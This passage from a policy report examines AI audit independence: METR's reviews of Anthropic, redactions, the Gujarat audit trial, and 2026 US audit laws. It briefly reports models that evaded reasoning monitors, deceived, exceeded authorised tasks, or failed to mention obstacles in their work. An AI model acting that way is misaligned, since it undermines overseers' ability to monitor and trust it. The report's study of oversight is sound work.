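Outside evaluators work on terms that the developer has agreed to, and these vary widely, even across reviews by the same evaluator of the same company. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received drafts with and without redactions, internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). For its March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to questions, and passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version (METR, 2026).

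Reviewers have less time when a review is tied to a release. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, under an unpaid agreement. It could test the model for ten business days and ran only a few tests. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, and then "Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit the text". METR approved the final wording, which appeared in Anthropic's system card.

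Anthropic then loosened these terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before METR's misalignment review, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Kanehiro Akinai (2026), of the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reported that six METR staff had received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto their risk analysis. The October review had started under the old terms.

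The first results under the new approach came out in November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

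| METR's 2026 work | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5.1, September** | Mostly answers and scores from Anthropic, plus ten business days of testing | Could review and edit | METR approved the edited text |
| **Misalignment review, October** | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact | No redactions |
| **Research speed-up, November** | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

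The October review had no redactions even though Anthropic had more power over it, probably in part because METR had seen less that Anthropic wanted to protect. A review without redactions is not necessarily more informative. The November assessment rests on better evidence, but the public has to take more of it on trust. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it, but they can't see it to check.

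Critics doubt that auditors can stay impartial while they work inside a company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who get a desk and join staff for Friday drinks find it harder to criticise people who have almost become friends. He also said that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. These two views are hard to reconcile in practice, because talking to staff every day builds those friendships.

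Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, also objected to Anthropic's right to redact. Amodei had said that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards replied that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The November assessment doesn't settle the argument. Anthropic let through METR's unfavourable view that the company may have crossed a warning threshold, but outsiders can't judge whether each redaction protected a real secret.

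An evaluator may also soften its findings in the hope of being invited back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that evaluators' own independence rules don't address this pressure. He also notes that one person who worked on the November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR had disclosed this, and nothing suggests that it affected the result. METR does the work unpaid, which removes one motive for leniency, but it still needs the company's permission.

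### Comparing developers

Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic because Anthropic has published long risk reports and let METR criticise them. That makes its faults easier to find than those of a company that publishes less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does compare companies, in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. All four agreed to take part, so the exercise can't show how a developer that refused would have fared.

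Studies based on public documents can include companies that don't cooperate. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some indicators and added new companies, so the fall doesn't mean that every developer had become more secretive. The index covers topics such as training data as well as safety tests, and it rewards disclosure, so a developer could score well by openly describing poor tests.

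Journalists have reported that developers shortened safety tests or published the results late. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside testers days, rather than months, to check new models. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can save a lot of time, but they mostly check for problems that someone has already thought of. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an experimental model, a label that allowed it to wait until the following month to publish its safety results.

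### Unfavourable results and a shelved model

Developers sometimes publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors over 11 months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists other alarming admissions, including a case where AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. He credits Anthropic with revealing things it didn't have to. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

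A self-audit can also stop a release. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had shown more deception and more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Postponing a flagship model is expensive, so this is good evidence that the tests affect OpenAI's release decisions.

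One shelved model is weaker evidence about self-audits in general. It shows that a developer's tests can fail a model, but not how often they pass one that should have failed. To estimate that, researchers would need to find dangerous models among those the company had approved, and the public hears about these only after an accident, a leak or an outside review. Companies also have more reason to publicise a release they stopped than a doubtful one they allowed.

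The type of fault also matters. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, so OpenAI's commercial interests partly matched the public's. Amazon was in a similar position when it dropped a résumé tool that was biased but also recommended unqualified people. A fault that customers never notice and that harms only outsiders would be a harder test of a self-audit. Anthropic's missing filters are closer to that kind of fault, and the public learned about them four months after the gap had closed.

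OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. It reported that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard, and decided for itself that the results were good enough.

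## Field experiments on auditor independence in other industries

Nobody knows what a different auditor would have concluded about HireVue's software, Facebook or Claude. Even a long run of favourable reports can't show how much an auditor's dependence on its client contributed to them, because the companies may have deserved them. A randomised trial could help by comparing reports from auditors chosen and paid by the companies, as usual, with reports from auditors chosen and paid by someone else. Searches of preprint servers and the wider web turn up no such trial for auditors of algorithms.

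*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* reports the most closely related experiment, which tests how factory audit reports change when a supplier chooses the auditor, pays the auditor or does both. The experiment took place in a laboratory, which let the researchers separate choice from payment, but no real factory had anything to lose. The best evidence from real auditors comes from a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

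### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

The written rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, and a plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

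Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). At those prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

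### What the trial changed

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 plants in the ordinary system and randomly selected 233 for a reformed one, which differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study.
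3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. These "backchecks" covered the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

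Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants in the ordinary system to find out how often the auditors there filed false readings. The researchers did not warn the auditors or give the results to the regulator.

### Effects on the reports and on pollution

| | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Backcheck readings within the legal limit |
|---|---|---|
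| **Ordinary system** | 85% | 56% |
| **Reformed system** | 67% | 62% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. These percentages are approximate because they combine several of the paper's estimates.

In the ordinary system, auditors' readings for airborne particles placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it. Backchecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit, compared with 7% over the limit in the auditors' reports. If the plants had clustered there because they spent just enough on filters to comply, the backchecks would have shown the same clustering. Auditors also reported some very clean plants as barely compliant, which made those clients look worse than they were, probably because inventing a safe number took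 less work than taking a reading.

Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their filters only on that day. This could explain part of the gap between audits and backchecks in the ordinary system. But plants in the reformed system had the same notice, and their gap was much smaller.

The reform also changed how the same auditors behaved. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance in the reformed system. A stricter comparison, which used only readings with matching backchecks, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The firms that had filed false reports were therefore able to file more accurate ones when the terms changed.

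About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. A fall of that size in biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

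The share of pollution readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, which left plants slightly over the limit with little to fear from an honest auditor. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half received a closure warning or lost their utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

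The reform also didn't lead more plants to file audits. Roughly 30% of plants in each group filed nothing in a typical year, and the researchers found signs that these included especially dirty plants in the ordinary system. New York's hiring law has a similar gap, since even the best auditor can't report on a company that doesn't commission an audit.

### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers tested the four changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each separately. *Outsider Oversight*, the review of audit systems by Raji and colleagues, cites the trial as showing that auditors were more accurate when a common pool paid them. But those auditors also had higher fees, clients who couldn't dismiss them, and a one-in-five chance of a backcheck.

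Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, which is how opinion shopping would work among auditors of algorithms. Auditors whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling have a reason to skip it, no matter who appointed them.

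The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary group when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise it, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the jump.

They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

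### Factory inspections in supply chains

A much larger set of data, covering many countries, comes from the inspections that clothing, electronics and toy brands require of their suppliers. These inspections can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Some of the workers were trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

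*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit, such as child labour, excessive hours or blocked exits. The study compared audits of the same factory, so that lasting differences between factories would not affect the results.

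| Feature of the audit | Difference in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| Supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| At least one auditor had inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| Best-trained auditor had taken seven more courses | About one more violation per audit |
| Longest-serving auditor had more years at the company | More, but with a smaller gain from each extra year |
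| All-female team instead of all-male | About 5% more |

Who paid for the audit mattered, but much less than the whole package of changes did in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brand usually decided who would pay and probably chose the auditing company in most cases. The supplier could then be paying an auditor it couldn't replace, so the 8% may be closer to the effect of payment alone. The two studies also measure different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

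Nobody randomised these audits. The auditing company told the researchers that it assigned staff mainly by language and availability, and that brands didn't use a factory's record to decide who paid for its audit. If so, the comparisons are fairly good. But Short and colleagues had no backchecks, so they can't show that the auditors who recorded more violations were more accurate, and some of those auditors may have written up trivial faults.

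### Financial audits before and after Enron

Enron, whose auditor was also its consultant, overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Researchers have since looked for the same conflict of interest elsewhere. According to *Outsider Oversight*, Causholli, Chambers and Payne found in 2014 that financial auditors tended to do worse audits for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. Private garages that test car emissions were also more likely to pass dirty cars when they had more to sell to the owners. But Bedford and colleagues found, in a study of takeovers, that the chance to sell other services did not lower the quality of accounting firms' expert reports.

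Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison of payment arrangements. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

After Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms. *Outsider Oversight* describes research showing that the board's inspections improved audits partly by driving weaker firms out of the market. Auditors the board could inspect also did better work than those it could not, most of whom audited foreign companies. Auditors in different countries differ in other ways, so inspections may not explain the whole gap. Complying with the act's reporting requirements is also expensive, costing the average listed company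 $2.2 million by one estimate.

The act also limits how long one partner can lead a company's audits. Research has found little benefit overall, although companies corrected their published accounts more often in the first two years after a change. A new partner may notice old mistakes, but also has to learn how the company works. Short and colleagues found that returning auditors recorded 4% fewer violations, which suggests that newcomers have a similar advantage, at least in factories.

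### What carries over to algorithms

In Gujarat, the regulator had already decided which pollutants to measure and what the limits were. The reform got auditors to report those measurements more accurately. Many narrow audits of algorithms are already accurate, but the company helped choose what they tested. For example, a randomly assigned auditor following the terms of the pymetrics audit would also have left out combined groups. Independent appointment would therefore help most if someone other than the company also set the scope.

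Backchecks need a measurement that a second person can repeat. Impact ratios are nearly repeatable, but sampling error makes them less reliable than pollution meter readings. Suppose two honest auditors test the biased tool described earlier, which has a true ratio of 0.70, and each samples 200 people from each group. Each auditor has about a 13% chance of finding a ratio of at least 0.8, so the two will reach opposite verdicts about 23% of the time (2 × 0.13 × 0.87). A regulator would have to judge auditors on their average accuracy over many checks, as the Gujarat bonus did, and not punish a single disagreement.

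Auditors have no agreed test they can repeat to check whether an AI model might undermine human control, so a bonus for matching the second auditor could reward them for guessing what the other will say. Food inspectors face a milder version of this problem. *Outsider Oversight* describes research in which inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time, but a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. Better training might likewise help AI auditors once they have an agreed standard to be trained in.

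A regulator could also plant a hidden flaw in a model and count how many auditors find it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Testing auditors this way would not require a general measure of safety, but an auditor who is good at finding planted flaws may still miss natural ones.

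The second check also has to be independent in its methods. The engineering colleges took their own samples, but auditors of AI increasingly use AI models, sometimes the same ones the audited company uses. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that a shared model is likely to have shared blind spots. Suppose the company's check and the auditor's each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults will escape both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share is:

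0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.055

That is 5.5%, over five times as many, even if the auditor is completely honest and the company pays it nothing.

Random assignment requires enough qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms worked in the trial's first year, and more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than it could use. Eleven firms carried out the New York hiring audits that researchers found, so a lottery there seems feasible. Random assignment would be harder for the most advanced AI models. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts own shares in the companies they would audit. There are also few clients, and an auditor that worked equally for five developers would get 20% of its income from each, more than the 10% or 15% that some independence rules might allow.

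An outside body could choose the auditors rather than assign them at random. According to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), this would reduce conflicts of interest but also cause delays, and private auditors may get less access than a public authority would. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer appointments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of a large platform would.

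An appointed auditor can still have other business with the company. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asks whether a large accounting firm that also audits a platform's finances would hesitate to criticise its algorithms. Such firms have often given platforms a negative overall opinion, but they could still be lenient on the duties that matter most to the client. The financial evidence gives regulators a reason to restrict an auditor's other services to the company even if they choose the auditor themselves.

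Two lessons from Gujarat apply even where nothing can be measured with a meter. First, a fee too low to cover the work suggests that nobody did it, and a regulator can check fees against costs in any industry. Second, honest reports changed behaviour mainly where plants had reason to fear the penalty. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly blames the failure of New York's hiring law partly on the lack of any requirement to stop using biased tools.

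## Safeguards in law and professional standards

The Gujarat reform took the choice of auditor away from the polluting plant. None of the rules that US lawmakers and AI companies adopted for AI audits in 2026 does the same. Some restrict how a company may pay its auditor or require it to give access and publish results, but most are not yet in effect.

The strictest law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, which requires the largest frontier AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to MLex (2026), it is the first US state law to require third-party audits of such companies. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that prepare for audits but do not require them. SB 813 (reprinted in GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to designate expert auditors as "independent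 verification organizations", and AB 1405 (reprinted in CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported all three laws, though both want Congress to set a national standard. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits nationally and override new state rules on the subject, but it has not advanced.

The White House has relied on promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026)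 reported that the accord is only "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation.

### Who may audit

Anyone can offer AI audits, so a company that wants an easy audit can hire a firm with little expertise or with close ties to its managers. From January 2029, California's AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to sell or carry out a "covered" audit, one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The company's own staff won't have to register, because the law applies only to people who audit on someone else's behalf.

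Registration won't show that an auditor is competent. To join the register, an auditor pays a fee and describes its services, the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. An earlier draft would have required enough detail for an outsider to judge whether those methods met industry standards. The state must announce that it doesn't endorse anyone on the register.

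California's SB 813 is more selective about auditors. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for expertise and independence by January 2028, and auditors applying for designation must submit the metrics and methods they propose to use. But companies don't have to hire a designated auditor.

AB 1405 also has rules on conflicts of interest. A firm can't audit a system it helped design, a conflict that was part of Arthur Andersen's problem at Enron. People can't audit a company while negotiating for a job there, or within 12 months of having significant responsibility there for the matter being audited. An early version would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, they can accept one as soon as the audit ends.

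Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complained in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the White House accord lacks such rules. She wrote that it asks developers to set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators test them, but doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's remedies, which include accreditation, should be treated with caution because Schellman sells the kind of accredited audit that stricter rules would favour, as the article disclosed. But her criticism fits what happened under the EU's Digital Services Act, where auditors working under the same loosely worded rules did very different amounts of testing.

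The EU's AI Act often lets a company act as its own auditor. The act classes AI systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit as high-risk. Under Article 43, the provider of most such systems checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, without involving an outside body. Some biometric systems need outside assessment, and AI in products such as medical devices follows the usual procedure for that product. According to the act's preamble, the arrangement is suitable for an initial phase because professional certifiers had little experience with these kinds of risk.

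A vendor of hiring software could therefore need an independent audit before New York employers can use its tool, yet approve the same tool on its own for the EU. The EU assessment covers far more than impact ratios, and authorities can inspect the paperwork later, but the vendor makes the initial decision on whether the tool passes. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

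### Too few auditors and no settled standards

Business groups object that lawmakers are regulating a profession that barely exists. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called the field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for complex audits. BSA, a software industry group, told MLex that California should build on emerging national and international standards instead of creating a separate regime. The newspaper column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) made a similar complaint about the Illinois law.

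The evidence partly supports them. Few of the auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed used a standardised framework, and far fewer people can assess a frontier model than can calculate an impact ratio. California's legislators had already removed audit requirements from bills on frontier AI and companion chatbots before passing them. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and to what standard.

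Supporters want to build that framework first. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, told CIO Dive that the California laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. Other states are still investigating; Virginia, for example, has told officials to study whether a scheme of independent verification organisations would work, according to DLA Piper (2026).

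The Chamber also opposed the seven-member state commission that the June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created to write the missing standards. It argued that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more expertise, but it also gives those companies a say in the standards that auditors may later use to judge them.

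### The evaluators' own standard

Some evaluators have written independence rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, publishes a standard called AEF-1, with a checklist that evaluators can fill in for each report. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

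Bak-Coleman argues that the details leave large gaps. The checklist asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses people who recently stopped working or consulting for the developer, or who have a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR truthfully recorded "No" for simultaneous employment and separately disclosed one evaluator's job talks with the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies, credits a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, but its AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the researcher's recent departure. These cases show that an evaluator can complete the checklist truthfully and leave out something a reader would want to know, though neither shows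 that a conflict changed a finding.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 does not expressly stop one developer from controlling the firm that evaluates its rival. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that the research company Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. There is no public sign that Anthropic has any control over the firm. Two US heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to a competing company can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

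People involved in the project had contacted Bak-Coleman after an earlier post about the forum's links to the AI industry, and had offered AEF-1 as evidence of its independence rules. By its own terms, the standard sets only minimum conditions. A small field can't easily exclude everyone who has worked for a developer, but disclosing their past jobs wouldn't require excluding them. AB 1405 would go further than AEF-1 by forbidding negotiations over job offers during a covered audit.

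### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Opinion shopping depends on a company's freedom to turn down a strict auditor. The Illinois act and SB 813 both forbid any payment that depends on the result. The Illinois act also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other.

These rules prohibit a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor can still hope for next year's contract. If two firms each charge a fixed $500,000 and one is known for finding problems, the developer can hire the other, even though neither fee depends on the result. An Illinois developer must hire an auditor every year and can switch each time without explaining why, much as X did in the EU after a critical report.

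SB 813 allows auditors to charge "reasonable market rates", but in Gujarat the market rate was too low to pay for a proper audit. A regulator would therefore need to compare fees with the cost of the work, not with what other companies pay.

The alternative is for someone other than the developer to pay the evaluator. In June 2026, Anthropic published proposals for regulating AI that included government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they would not depend on any one developer. Each developer would still engage its own evaluator, so the proposals would adopt only one part of the package that made audits in Gujarat more accurate.

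A developer might reasonably object to showing its most valuable secrets to a firm it didn't choose. A regulator could address this concern by letting the developer reject an appointed auditor for a stated conflict of interest, such as work for a rival. The regulator would still need enough auditors to choose from.

Cost is a stronger objection when the company is small. A $200,000 audit would equal 10% of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $2 million but 0.04% for a company that earns $500 million. Desai warns that smaller developers could be priced out. The Illinois act avoids this by covering only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. New York's hiring law has no such exemption.

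### What an audit must cover

If the law sets a minimum scope, a company can't limit an audit to its safest product or easiest question. Under an Illinois act, the auditor has to check whether the developer complied with all the duties in one section. The main duty is to publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including tests for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and the risks of using a model inside the company.

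The act covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain acts by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. An audit under the act need not examine discrimination. The act also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer that built an equally capable model with less computing power would be exempt.

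Within that scope, the developer still sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes its own safeguards. Suppose its framework treats a model as dangerous only if it can complete every step of a cyberattack without help. A model that completes nine steps out of ten would fall below the threshold, and an auditor could correctly report that the developer had followed its framework. The US Federal Trade Commission's privacy assessments have the same weakness. If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so readers can at least see when a threshold has changed.

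AB 1405 requires an auditor's report to state its scope, any matters within that scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. This would reveal some unfinished work, but the auditor would not have to list topics that the company had excluded from the start. For example, an auditor hired to examine only HireVue's early-career assessments would not have to mention the custom ones.

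The Chamber of Commerce argues that AI has too many uses for general standards to fit them all. Regulators can respond by setting the scope of audits one harm at a time, as O'Neil recommends. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed mandatory testing of the most powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. But auditors can treat the required scope as the most they need to cover. In New York, they had little commercial reason to do more than the law required.

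### Access and trade secrets

An auditor who sees only a company's documents or a tidy sample of its data may miss faults. The Illinois act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the act. Access to the unredacted versions matters because withheld examples changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring.

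The act's audit clause doesn't expressly mention interviewing staff or testing the models. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have given auditors access to personnel and records. Anthropic's proposals would give evaluators reasonable answers to their questions and access to a developer's most capable models.

Companies fear leaks of trade secrets, and leaks about frontier models could also help criminals. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises, keep what they see confidential, and take no notes or copies. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to justify a finding later. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for ten years. A company could protect its secrets and preserve that record by keeping the auditor's notes in a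 secure room on its premises, provided the company couldn't alter or destroy them.

These rights belong only to auditors whom the company has hired. Journalists and academics who audit a system without permission get nothing from the Illinois or California laws and may still be sued over how they collect data. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues proposed legally protected access for outside auditors and an oversight board. The board could vet auditors first, which would help address the objection that open access would let anyone demand a company's secrets by claiming to be an auditor.

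### Publication

A company can withhold a critical audit report or release only a flattering summary. Under the Illinois act, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's full report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Readers will be able to compare the company's summary with the auditor's words, as critics eventually did with HireVue.

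AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The Illinois developer redacts its own report. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The copy it sends to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency is also redacted. The act exempts unredacted reports held by these offices from freedom of information requests, which implies that they may sometimes hold one, but it doesn't give them one routinely. Officials will therefore often be no more able than the public to judge whether a redaction protects a legitimate secret or hides something embarrassing.

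Anthropic's proposals would partly address the problem of redactions by having an evaluator who had seen the unredacted risk report publish a view on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. METR's November assessment, in which Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, suggests that this would help readers but would not let them check the conclusion themselves.

Published reports are also of little use if nobody can find or compare them. After their study of New York's audits, Gerchick and colleagues recommended a central archive, fixed formats for the results and the preservation of old versions. An archive would have preserved the reports that employers overwrote, though it couldn't have included audits they never published. A fixed format would have made it obvious when an auditor left out the number of applicants or used the wrong comparison group. These changes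 would require employers to reveal only what the New York law already makes public, so the trade-secret objection is weak here.

Illinois has adopted a small part of this. Developers must publish summaries of their own risk assessments in a machine-readable format, but the rule doesn't cover the audit reports. The two state offices will receive a copy of every audit report and could easily archive them, but the act doesn't require it.

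### Acting on the findings

Companies sometimes accept a finding and carry on as before. In the 1980s, an audit found that American Airlines' booking system, which other airlines also used, always showed American's flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. According to the Assembly committee, the company's president told Congress that this was "the competitive raison d'etre" for building the system. Regulators eventually stepped in.

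Under the Illinois act, the auditor must describe any material breach of the developer's duties and recommend improvements where appropriate. The developer doesn't have to follow the recommendations, but it remains liable for the breach. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest developer the act covers, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue, while the Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6%.

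The act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their own frameworks. This could deter a developer from advertising a narrow audit as proof that a system is safe overall. The ban would be harder to apply to a statement that is true but incomplete, such as Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

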